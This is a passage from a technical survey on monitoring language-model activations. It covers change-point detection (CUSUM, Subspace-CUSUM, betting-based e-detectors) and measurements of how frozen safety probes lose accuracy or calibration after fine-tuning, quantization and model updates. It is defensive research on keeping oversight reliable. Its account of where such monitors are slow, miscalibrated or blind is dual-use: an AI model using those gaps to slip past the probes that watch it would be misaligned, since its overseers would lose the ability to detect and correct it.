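The two covariance matrices differ only along u, so both terms are simple. The ratio of the determinants is 1 + ρ, and the difference between the inverses is uuᵀ/σ² times ρ/(1 + ρ). This gives

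log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) = (ρ / (2σ²(1 + ρ))) (uᵀx)² − ½ log(1 + ρ).

Dividing by the positive factor in front of (uᵀx)² changes only the scale. The test then becomes

S ← max(S, 0) + (uᵀx)² − c,  c = σ²(1 + 1/ρ) log(1 + ρ),

with an alarm when S reaches a threshold b.

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 1, the constant c is 1.386. Before the change, (uᵀx)² averages 1, so S loses an average of 0.386 per activation and stays near zero. After the change, (uᵀx)² averages 2, so S gains an average of 0.614 per activation until it crosses the threshold. Without the reset at zero, a long period without drift would push S far below zero and delay the alarm after a real change.

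### The cost of rare false alarms

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower, but not at the same rate. The ARL grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. For a known change, the delay is therefore roughly

log(ARL) / I,

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change, or the information that each observation carries. For the spiked covariance, Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2018), in *First-Order Optimal Sequential Subspace Change-Point Detection*, give I = ½(ρ − log(1 + ρ)). When observations are independent and both distributions are known, no test with the same ARL has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

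At ρ = 1, I is 0.153. An ARL of 1,000 then gives a delay of about 45 observations, and each tenfold increase in the ARL adds another 15.

Suppose a monitor samples 10 activations a second and the operator accepts one false alarm a month. The ARL has to be

10 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 26 million.

The logarithm of the false-alarm target is only 17.1, so an operator who knew in advance which direction to watch could meet this demanding target with a detection delay of about 111 observations, or 11 seconds, at ρ = 1.

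Most monitors run several tests at once, for instance on different layers, and each test adds false alarms of its own. The union bound limits the total. For m tests and any time H,

P(at least one test alarms by H) ≤ P(test 1 alarms by H) + … + P(test m alarms by H).

If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, a test with an average run length (ARL) of A raises one by time H with probability of about H/A, as long as H is much shorter than A. For ten tests with an ARL of 260 million each, the probability that at least one raises a false alarm by time H is therefore at most about H divided by 26 million, the same as for one test with an ARL of 26 million. This bound holds however strongly the tests depend on one another. For a known change, raising the ARL tenfold lengthens the detection delay by only 13%.

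If false alarms average one a month, the chance of at least one in a given month is 63%. To keep that chance below 5% across ten tests, each test can have at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per month, which requires an average run length (ARL) of about 5.2 billion.

Wang aimed for the same 0.5% false-alarm rate, testing each of five spectral statistics for increases and decreases, but had only two healthy runs for setting the thresholds. Two runs could not confirm a rate of 0.5%, because the observed rate can only be 0, 50% or 100%. The monitor later raised false alarms on new healthy runs. Wang also simulated a monitor that combined 12 independent statistics, with thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series. On new series, it raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

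The same problem affects a deployed service. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, an operator needs about three months of healthy traffic with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a month. If the limit is one every ten months, the operator needs about 30 months. In practice, the operator would have to estimate the ARL from simulated healthy traffic or a theoretical formula, and the estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

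Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, also point out that a test with a finite ARL will eventually raise an alarm on unchanged data, whatever its threshold. Someone who stops at that alarm and reports a change is certain to be wrong. They propose limiting the ratio of the error to the expected monitoring time instead. If this ratio is at most α, the error over an expected B observations is at most αB. To keep the error to 5% over a month of 26 million observations, α would be about 2 in a billion.

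Their procedures also identify which streams have changed, which takes more evidence than raising a general alarm. An operator who would retest every tool after any alarm doesn't need that information.

### Subspace-CUSUM

The operator rarely knows the new direction u. Subspace-CUSUM replaces it with an estimate:

1. Hold each vector x back until w more vectors have arrived.
2. Compute the covariance of those w later vectors and take its leading eigenvector û, scaled to length 1.
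3. Update S ← max(S, 0) + (ûᵀx)² − c.
4. Raise an alarm when S reaches b. By then, w further observations have passed since x arrived, and these count towards the delay.

The estimate comes from later data so that û and x are independent. If x were in the window, û would tilt towards x and make (ûᵀx)² too large even without a change. This effect is large in high dimensions. For pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, d = 4,096 and w = 2,300, a standard formula for the largest eigenvalue puts the window's sample variance along its leading eigenvector at about (1 + √(d/w))² = 5.45. (ûᵀx)² would therefore average about 5.45 for vectors inside the window, compared with 1 for a new vector.

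Earlier vectors would also be independent of x. But just after a change, a window of earlier vectors would hold mostly old data, whereas a window of later vectors holds only new data.

Independence also makes it possible to choose the drift constant c. Before the change, (ûᵀx)² averages σ² whatever û happens to be. After the change, û equals u plus an error at right angles to it, and for large w this error has variance (1 + ρ)/(wρ²) in each of d − 1 directions. Because of the error, û picks up only part of the new variance, and the average of (ûᵀx)² is approximately

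σ²(1 + ρ)(1 − (d − 1)/(wρ)).

The constant c must lie between the two averages, so that S falls before the change and rises after it. Xie and colleagues use the midpoint, calculated for the smallest ρ the operator wants to detect, so the operator doesn't need to know the true ρ. If w is not much larger than d, they recommend finding the second average by simulation.

They compared the exact CUSUM, Subspace-CUSUM and the largest-eigenvalue test on simulated data with d = 5, θ = σ² = 1 and w = 20. The averages before and after the change are then 1 and 1.6, so the midpoint is 1.3. They set the thresholds by simulation so that all three tests had the same ARL. The exact CUSUM was fastest, as it must be. Subspace-CUSUM was always faster than the largest-eigenvalue test, and its advantage grew with the ARL. Subspace-CUSUM improved further when they chose the best window between 1 and 50 for each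 ARL, and the best window grew as false alarms became rarer.

If the change comes in the middle of a simulated stream, the largest-eigenvalue statistic may already be high by chance, and at low ARLs the test can appear to detect the change faster than the exact CUSUM. Xie and colleagues therefore compared worst-case delays, which for the eigenvalue test means that earlier data contribute nothing to the statistic.

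They also checked two formulas for the threshold of the largest-eigenvalue test, with d = 10 and w = 200. For an ARL of 5,000, the correct threshold was 1.633 per observation in the window. A formula that ignores the overlap between successive windows gave 1.738, which in their simulations would produce an ARL of more than 50,000. A formula that accounts for the overlap gave 1.699, which would still produce an ARL of more than 20,000. Both thresholds are too high, which reduces false alarms but slows detection, so simulation is the better way to set the threshold when the operator can simulate healthy data realistically.

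### How large a window a rotation needs

The change considered so far has been a new direction emerging from noise. In a rotation, an existing direction u₁ turns by an angle φ to become u₂, so the covariance changes from σ²I + θu₁u₁ᵀ to σ²I + θu₂u₂ᵀ.

Xie and colleagues reduce this to the earlier problem by removing the component of every activation along u₁. Before the change, only noise remains. After it, the part of u₂ at right angles to u₁ also remains, and the squared length of that part is

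1 − (u₁ᵀu₂)² = 1 − cos²φ = sin²φ.

The rotation therefore looks like a new signal of strength θ sin²φ in d − 1 dimensions. After a 30° turn, this signal has a quarter of the original strength, and after a 10° turn only 3%. Removing u₁ also discards some evidence, because the rotation lowers the variance along u₁, so the best test for the reduced problem is not quite the best test for the original one. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 10, a 30° turn lowers that variance from 11 to 8.5.

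For Subspace-CUSUM to work, the average of (ûᵀx)² has to be larger after the change than before. With the approximation above, this requires

w > (D′ − 1)(1 + ρ′)/ρ′²,

where D′ = d − 1 is the reduced dimension and ρ′ = ρ sin²φ is the reduced signal-to-noise ratio. The table applies the condition to d = 4,096 and ρ = 10. The two delays assume an ARL of 26 million. The last column is for a CUSUM on the energy outside the reference direction, with a Gaussian approximation and a known size of change.

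| Turn | Reduced ratio ρ′ | Delay if the new direction is known | Window must exceed | Delay using outside energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 10 | 4 or 5 | 450 | 2,800 |
| 30° | 2.5 | 27 | 2,300 | 45,000 |
| 10° | 0.30 | 900 | 58,600 | 3.1 million |

At 10 activations a second, collecting enough evidence along a known direction takes about four minutes (2,300 vectors), while finding the new direction takes more than an hour and a half (58,600 vectors). The larger window must also store about 240 million numbers, so it loses the low memory use that makes streaming trackers attractive.

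The window sizes are asymptotic conditions, not detection delays. At exactly 2,300 vectors, (ûᵀx)² would have nearly the same average before and after the change, so S would hardly rise. A working window must be larger, and the delay is the whole window plus the time S takes to reach its threshold. The condition also relies on an approximation for û that holds only when w is well above the limit. More exact results from random matrix theory show that û begins to carry information about the new direction at roughly d/ρ′² vectors, which is about 655 for the 30° turn and 45,000 for the 10° turn. The window sizes are therefore of about the right order of magnitude, at least for small turns.

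Xie and colleagues prove that Subspace-CUSUM is asymptotically as fast as the exact CUSUM: the ratio of their delays tends to 1 as the ARL goes to infinity. This is little comfort at the sizes used here. Their formula for the best window is

√(2(D′ − 1) log ARL) / (ρ′ − log(1 + ρ′)),

which comes to about 300 vectors for the 30° turn, far below the 2,300 that their own condition requires. The theory lets the ARL grow while the dimension stays fixed, but here log(ARL) is 17 and the dimension is over 4,000.

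Outside energy doesn't require searching for a direction, but it is very sensitive to changes in the background variance. With σ² = 1, the energy averages 4,095 before the change, and the 30° turn adds 2.5. A 0.06% rise in the variance of ordinary traffic would increase the average by about the same amount.

### Where language-model data depart from the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the vectors are independent, that they are Gaussian, and that their distribution stays fixed until the change. Language model activations violate all three assumptions.

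Neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average dot product between activations at different distances within a text in Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Pythia models. This autocorrelation, summed over distances, grew roughly steadily with depth. Part of it came from a component that all the tokens of a text share. After they subtracted each text's mean, the remaining autocorrelation levelled off in the second half of the network.

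So 2,300 tokens from a few conversations give a monitor much less information than 2,300 independent vectors would. The shared component could also look like a new direction while one conversation fills the window. A busy service can largely avoid both problems by sampling each activation from a different conversation, but a monitor for a single conversation can't.

The distribution of activations also changes within a single healthy text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of activations, a measure of how many independent ways they vary, rises steadily with position in the text. The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. A detector that compares the end of a conversation with its beginning may therefore raise an alarm just because the text has become longer. Comparing each token's activation with reference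 activations from similar positions would be better.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, shows how CUSUM performs when its model of the data is wrong. The task was to detect as soon as possible when a language model starts to make things up. The detectors used 33 features of each token, such as text statistics and log-probabilities, rather than activations. Itkin tested them on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained hallucinations, with thresholds that allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens.

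| Detector | Average delay in tokens, when it caught the onset |
|---|---|
| CUSUM with Gaussian densities | about 41 |
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 |
| Theoretical minimum | 1.3 |

The Gaussian CUSUM was slower than a simple linear classifier that accumulates nothing. Itkin attributes this to the Gaussian model's poor fit to the features, which makes the sum accumulate noise. The learned CUSUM did much better, mostly because it scored each token better. Accumulation accounted for about a quarter of its improvement over the linear classifier.

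Even the good detectors missed most onsets, with recall near 30%. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average delay rose to 56–66 tokens. The texts were about 120 tokens long, so this false-alarm budget allowed an average of slightly more than one false alarm per text. A monitor with an ARL in the millions would have to be far stricter.

The features of hallucinated and faithful tokens differed more in their spread than in their average, which is mildly encouraging for methods that track the covariance. A covariance-based CUSUM caught 6.5 percentage points more hallucination onsets than the best classifier that scores one token at a time, though only for texts from open-weight models.

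Itkin's data also show how much dependence between tokens affects the false-alarm rate. The learned score had a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens. If tokens were independent, the ARL would grow like e^(0.95h) with the threshold h, but the measured growth was only about e^(0.044h). An operator who used the independence formula to get an ARL of 26 million would set the threshold at 18. At the measured rate, that threshold would raise the ARL by a factor of only about 2.2, and the operator would get constant false alarms.

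Requiring several high scores in a row is a common way to make alarms more robust, but it may not make them earlier. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares probes that need 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens, with the threshold reset for each to keep the same 5% limit on false alarms. Longer runs allowed a lower threshold, which flagged more tokens before the failure. But the first alarm did not come earlier, because it could only sound once the run was complete.

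Healthy traffic also varies by hour and by topic. In the earlier example with variances 9, 4 and 1 and k = 2, suppose that the average activations for programming questions and other prompts are 4 units apart along axis 3, and that the variance of 1 on that axis is the variance within each group. If 5% of prompts are about programming, the total variance along axis 3 is 1.76. If that share rises to 50% at night, the variance becomes 5. This exceeds the 4 along axis 2, so axis 3 replaces axis 2 in the active subspace, and one principal angle jumps from 0° to 90° even though the model has not changed and the prompts are ordinary.

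Smaller variations also cause false alarms, because CUSUM accumulates them. With ρ = 1 and a threshold set for one false alarm a month at 10 activations a second, the exact CUSUM gives a false alarm about every four hours if the healthy variance along u is 10% higher than assumed, and every few minutes if it is 20% higher. If the variance is more than 39% higher, S rises on average until it triggers an alarm.

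For such streams, Xie recommends looking for a change in the conditional distribution of a monitored score given everything that came before. The score may then depend on the hour, the topic or the previous turn without counting as drift, and an alarm should come only when the relationship between the score and its past changes. To use this for rotation, an operator would need a model that predicts the healthy score from the hour, the topic and the recent past, and would run the test on the prediction errors. Flaws in that model would cause additional false alarms.

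### Monitoring by betting

A newer family of tests controls the ARL without assuming Gaussian or independent data. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines an e-detector as a non-negative statistic M whose expected value at the time of stopping, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of observations, whatever stopping rule the operator uses.

If the detector raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, the average run length (ARL) to a false alarm is at least 1/α, because M is at least 1/α at a false alarm and its expected value at that time cannot exceed the expected waiting time, which is the ARL.

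One way to build an e-detector is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

M ← (1 + M)(1 + λr).

Before each observation, the bettor adds one unit of money to the pot M and stakes a fraction of the pot, set by λ. In healthy data, the return r must average zero or less, given all earlier observations. The bettor then can't expect to profit unless something changes, so a very large pot is evidence of a change.

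For a rotation alarm, r could be the share of an activation's energy outside the reference subspace, minus a ceiling m₀. The guarantee would hold as long as the expected share in healthy traffic, given the past, never exceeds m₀, even if traffic varies by hour and topic and tokens depend on one another. However, setting m₀ high enough to cover the most unusual healthy hour makes the monitor less sensitive, so it may miss a rotation that happens when the share is normally low.

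E-detectors are also easy to combine, because the average of several e-detectors is an e-detector. Ten of them can therefore share one alarm, which fires when their average reaches 26 million. If only one grows, it has to reach 260 million, as under the union bound, but the alarm comes sooner if several grow.

The operator still has to know the healthy average, or at least an upper limit for it. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from a calibration set of healthy examples. At each step, the method trains a classifier to tell recent observations from older ones, then bets that the next observation will score higher than the calibration examples. The method suits a rotation whose new direction nobody knows in advance.

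Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted in the 60 days before and after a known update. At the same nominal ARL, monitors that learned what to bet on generally detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure on all three datasets. On the clinical notes, monitors that used text embeddings were among the fastest. None of the experiments used the internal activations of a deployed language model or measured rotation.

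Their proof that the method controls the ARL requires the calibration set to grow without limit. In their experiments 30 examples were enough, but that does not show that 30 would be enough for an ARL of 26 million. Suppose the classifier stays fixed, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, λ is 0.5, and the calibration average is too low by one standard error, or 0.037. The bettor has a small advantage on every healthy observation, and the pot reaches 26 million after about 1,000 of them. An error in the other direction would make false alarms extremely rare, so the ARL averaged over many calibration sets could look acceptable even if a particular monitor was useless. With 10,000 examples, an error of one standard error would be too small to make the pot grow.

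The method is also less general than e-detectors. Zhou and colleagues assume that observations are independent and that calibration examples come from the same fixed distribution as the healthy stream. Sampling from separate conversations would make independence more plausible. The second assumption is harder to meet when healthy traffic has no single distribution. If the calibration set came only from weekdays, the first weekend would count as a change, and an alarm would be correct even though every probe might still work.

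## Frozen probes after fine-tuning and quantization

A detector that quickly flags a change in the activations is still useless if every probe works after the change. Duan trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze the probes, and scored them again after twelve kinds of update to the models. This is the fullest measurement of how often routine updates break probes.

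### The updates and the criteria

Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantization. Four store the weights in fewer bits, and the fifth also rounds the activations to 8 bits.

The other seven use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

Duan used rank 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a square matrix at Qwen2.5-7B's width of 3,584, this means training about 115,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. The activations can still change in far more than 16 directions, because adapters usually modify many matrices and later layers transform the result.

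Each model had three LoRA adapters, one each for following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal data. Duan tested each adapter twice, first as a separate add-on and then merged into W. The last update was QLoRA, which quantizes the base model to 4 bits and then trains an adapter on top of it, here for safety.

Duan trained probes to detect four things: harmful prompts, personal data, high-stakes situations (in synthetic text), and requests that a model should refuse, mixed with safe requests that only sound unsafe. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions on different subsamples of the data. The full grid has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but three quantization formats had no public Gemma version, which leaves 2,520.

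Staleness is judged by two criteria. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is a final AUROC below 0.70. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Because both criteria use AUROC, they do not detect updates that only push more benign prompts over a fixed threshold.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
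|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Low-bit weights (GPTQ or AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The split does not depend on the exact cutoff. With any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, quantization caused big drops in fewer than 7% of cells, and each kind of fine-tuning caused them in more than 35%.

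The percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent cells. Separate and merged adapters broke almost exactly the same probes, so the merged cells nearly repeat the separate ones. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model, and the five versions of each probe share most of their training data. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with different random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

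Activations also move slightly when nobody updates the model. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied only the batch size and numerical precision in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the batch size moved activations by about 1% of their length, but across all configurations only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts changed. The noise was generally largest along the directions where activations already varied most, so it should hardly rotate the active subspace.

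Generated text is less stable because rounding differences changed which tokens the model chose. By the 20th token, a quarter of the paired bfloat16 runs had diverged. An operator who compares two runs token by token could mistake this divergence for drift.

### Why some probes broke more often

The refusal probe had big drops in 7.9% of its cells, the high-stakes probe in 21.0%, the harmfulness probe in 35.9%, and the personal-data probe in 57.1%. Quantization accounts for a third of each probe's cells but caused only 16 big drops in total. After fine-tuning alone, the rate is therefore at least about 82% for the personal-data probe and at most 12% for the refusal probe.

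Part of this gap comes from the AUROC scale. If the scores of both classes are Gaussian with equal spread, and their means are s standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Tsatsos uses this formula to convert AUROC into class separation. Before the updates, the median AUROC was 0.993 for refusal and 0.848 for personal data. If an update removed 30% of the separation in both cases, the refusal probe would fall to 0.957 and the personal-data probe to 0.764, and only the second would count as a big drop.

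The formula gives a loss of separation of about 31% for personal data and 8% to 12% for the other three when applied to Duan's median results. The personal-data probe is therefore more fragile, but not by the factor of seven that the big-drop rates suggest.

Duan proposes two explanations. First, two of the seven fine-tuning updates directly trained the model to handle personal data differently. Second, details such as a phone number may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than the directions for broad themes such as harmfulness. Duan did not test the second explanation, but if it is right, the most fragile probe reads directions that a tracker of the active subspace leaves out.

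### Whether the signal moved or disappeared

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer encodes the information or now encodes it along a different direction. Training a new probe on the updated activations helps distinguish these causes. In 42 cells where Duan did this, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models mostly still encoded the information, but along different directions.

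The old probe can also be repaired without new labels. The method, called label-free realignment, has three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model, and store both sets of activations.
2. Fit a linear map A that turns each updated activation x′ into a close match for the old activation x.
3. Give the frozen probe Ax′ instead of x′.

After realignment, the probe's score is w·(Ax′) + b, which equals (Aᵀw)·x′ + b, so realigning the activations is the same as replacing the probe's weight vector w with Aᵀw. The prompts used to fit A don't need to be related to what the probe detects, and the same A can be used for every probe at a layer.

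Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70, but the results were much better than that. The personal-data probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse.

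The method needs the old model, or its stored activations on prompts that can be rerun. It does not help when the weights stay the same but users start sending different prompts.

Successful realignment doesn't show that the activations only rotated, since a linear map can also stretch and shear. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) separated these effects in small transformers, where frozen probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a linear map plus an offset) restored the probes in all nine cases. In the three cases where Dingeto also tried more restricted maps, a pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and nearly full recovery needed a non-rotational change of rank 16 to 64.

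The half that rotation could not repair involves changes that can occur without rotating the active subspace. However, two of those three comparisons were between models trained from different random seeds, and only one was between an earlier and a later version of the same model, so the proportion may differ for routine updates.

Refitting a probe does not always restore its original score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so about half of the loss remained after refitting. A rotation can't explain that half, because a refitted linear probe can rotate its weight vector to match.

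How well a probe works after fine-tuning may also depend on the position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Frozen probes worked almost as well after post-training at positions within the text. At the last position, where the answer begins, even probes trained on the post-trained model detected authorship less well than probes did before post-training in four of six model families.

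Duan's probes all read the last token of a prompt in chat format, whereas Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of a raw prompt. This could be one reason so many of Duan's probes failed and none of Tsatsos's did.

### Simulated drift in a toxicity classifier

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a toxicity classifier on the last-token activations of 7,000 online comments, with each activation scaled to length 1. They then froze the classifier and, instead of updating the language model, shifted the activations of 2,000 test comments in three ways: adding independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate, adding the same vector to every activation, or applying an approximate rotation.

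The parameter σ sets the size of all three shifts, but the same σ produces very different angles. Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1°, which is far too low for Gaussian noise. With 896 coordinates, the noise has a typical length of 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, which turns an activation by about 31°. The table gives the angles implied by their formulas.

| σ | Gaussian noise | Same vector added | Rotation |
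|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | 2.5° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

The classifier's AUROC started between 0.85 and 0.90. Gaussian noise with σ below 0.01 reduced it by less than 5%, but by σ = 0.028 it was at chance. This sudden collapse is the effect of a 40° rotation, which the noise produces even at such a small σ.

An operator who watched only the classifier's average confidence would have underestimated the failure. As accuracy fell to 51.7%, average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.8. A logistic classifier computes confidence from a score's distance to the threshold, and the noise often moved scores to the wrong side without reducing that distance.

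At the largest shifts, all three kinds of drift reduced the AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52, and rotation lowered it slightly more than noise did. The result for the added vector is hard to reconcile with its formula, because adding one vector to every activation changes every score by almost the same amount, even after rescaling to length 1, so the ranking of the scores should barely change.

The rotation result is plausible because the damage depends on which other direction gets mixed into the one the probe reads. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.88 and reads a direction with variance 1 within each class. A 13.5° rotation preserves 97% of the distance between the class means. If the rotation mixes in a direction that has equal variance and carries no information about the classes, the AUROC falls only to 0.87. If that uninformative direction has 100 times the variance, the variance of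 the scores rises from 1 to 6.4 and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

The same angle of rotation can therefore be harmless to a frozen probe or ruin it. Tsatsos found rotations of 30° to 35° in four distilled models, which developers had fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model. If the variances had been equal, the frozen probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the class separation, but they kept 88% to 98%.

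A subspace tracker would respond differently to the simulated shifts. Independent noise adds the same variance in every direction, so the true subspace doesn't rotate, even though the classifier is useless. But the energy outside the reference subspace would rise sharply, and monitoring it could trigger an alarm. A fixed rotation turns the subspace, and a tracker could detect it if the angle were large compared with the tracker's own noise.

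Sahoo and colleagues call the failure irreversible. This is fair for independent noise, which no map can remove, but all their simulated rotations have an exact inverse, so realignment would restore the classifier. They also caution that real updates may produce different kinds of drift.

### Probes that tolerate movement

Instead of detecting rotation, an operator could use probes that are less sensitive to it. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe an activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. With anchors a₁, …, aₘ, the probe reads the m numbers

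arccos(x·aᵢ / (‖x‖‖aᵢ‖)).

Applying the same rotation to x and all the anchors leaves these angles unchanged. The method was designed to move probes between independently trained models, where the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance on average. Bakker and Louizos also tested it on updates to a single model.

The probes were trained to recognise unsafe prompts in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B before the models were either quantized or fine-tuned to refuse unsafe requests. One version of the anchored probe read a single layer, and the other joined the activations of six layers before computing the angles. The table gives the change in AUROC, averaged over the six layers for single-layer probes.

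| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, quantized | −0.023 to −0.036 | −0.023 to −0.026 | −0.003 |
| 7B, quantized | −0.002 to −0.003 | −0.002 to −0.004 | −0.001 to +0.001 |
| 3B, LoRA or QLoRA | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| 7B, LoRA or QLoRA | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

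The six-layer probe was clearly the most robust, but anchoring may not be the reason. With a single layer, anchoring helped on the smaller model and hurt on the larger one. The comparison did not include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers together, so much of the benefit could come from using more layers.

The anchors in this test also kept their old activations after the update, so a rotation shared by prompts and anchors would not cancel. Bakker and Louizos then recomputed the anchors with the updated model, which would cancel such a rotation exactly. This removed 41% to 49% of the loss for the single-layer probes on the fine-tuned 7B model. It gave no consistent benefit for the six-layer probes and sometimes nearly doubled their loss. Movement shared by prompts and anchors, including rotation, therefore explains at most part of the loss.

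The ordinary probes also complicate Duan's ranking of fragile and stable probes. Duan's refusal probe used the same prompts from the XSTest test set and one of the same models, but its median AUROC fell by only 0.005 across all updates. The fine-tuning data were different, so a probe that works after one safety update may fail after another.

### Would a rotation alarm have fired?

Duan's results don't settle this question directly, because the benchmark measured AUROC, not principal angles. A plot of the leading principal components shows the updated activations shifted away from the old ones with the classes still separated, but a change in the mean could produce such a shift. Duan states that the study does not explain which internal directions moved. The direction a probe needs to read evidently changed, but the change could have occurred inside the active subspace, outside it, or through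 a rotation of the whole subspace.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score, can't show whether all activations have rotated together either. It checks whether the same pairs of inputs remain similar to each other, and a shared rotation doesn't change that. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reported CKA scores between 0.960 and 0.999 for activations before and after LoRA, where 1 is a perfect match, but these high scores are compatible with any amount of rotation.

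Evidence from single directions suggests that an alarm might fire after fine-tuning whether or not a probe has failed. Tsatsos found that distillation turned the direction from safe to unsafe prompts about as much as it turned 38 control directions based on unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". If the active subspace turned as much, an alarm set at 15° would have fired for every successor model in the study, although the probe still worked on all of them. No one measured the angles of the subspace in these models, so this too is an inference.

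An alarm that fired after every fine-tuning update and never after quantization would catch 752 of the 768 big drops (98%) in Duan's benchmark. But 55% of its alarms would be for probes that had no big drop. It would also do no better than Duan's simple rule of retesting probes after any fine-tuning.

A more selective alarm is also difficult because the rotation of a layer's subspace is a single measurement for all the probes at that layer. Fine-tuning broke most of the personal-data probes but few of the refusal probes, so an alarm based only on rotation will often be wrong about one of these groups. To do better, it would need to account for what each probe measures.

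Duan built a predictor of how a frozen probe's AUROC will change after a model update, using only information available before the updated model is tested. Its inputs include the kind of update, the probe's task and layer, its original accuracy, the length of its weight vector, and the distance between the two classes in the old activations. For kinds of update not seen in training, the predictor's ranking of the AUROC changes had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model not seen in training, the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64).

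The geometric inputs improved the predictions more than anything else added to the basic facts about the update and the probe, but they describe only the old model. A direct test of the rotation alarm would add the principal angles between the old and new subspaces and check whether the ranking improves. The angle between each probe's weight vector and the old active subspace would also be worth adding, to identify the probes that mostly read directions outside that subspace.

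## Probe thresholds that fail while the ranking survives

Duan's AUROC criteria can't detect when a probe's threshold stops working but its ranking of prompts still holds. Shire and Kim measured how often this happens when developers release new versions of open models.

### One threshold, 16 updates

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of a set of benign prompts. They kept the probe and threshold fixed, replaced the model with a later public version, and measured how many other benign prompts scored above the old threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, which gives 18 main update-dataset pairs. A 1% threshold depends on a few high-scoring prompts, so they redrew the benign prompts 1,000 times for each pair and averaged the results.

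A probe fails closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, so that it blocks many ordinary requests. It fails open when the rate falls by at least half. A threshold that is too high for the new scores reduces false positives, but it also lets more harmful prompts through.

The first phase covered seven updates. Six turned a base model into an instruction-tuned assistant, and the seventh replaced the base model Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Probes failed closed in eight of this phase's nine cells. The second phase covered nine updates, mostly from one instruction-tuned model to the next or between stages of post-training. Probes failed closed in two of its nine cells and open in one. The table shows a selection.

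| Update | Phase | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
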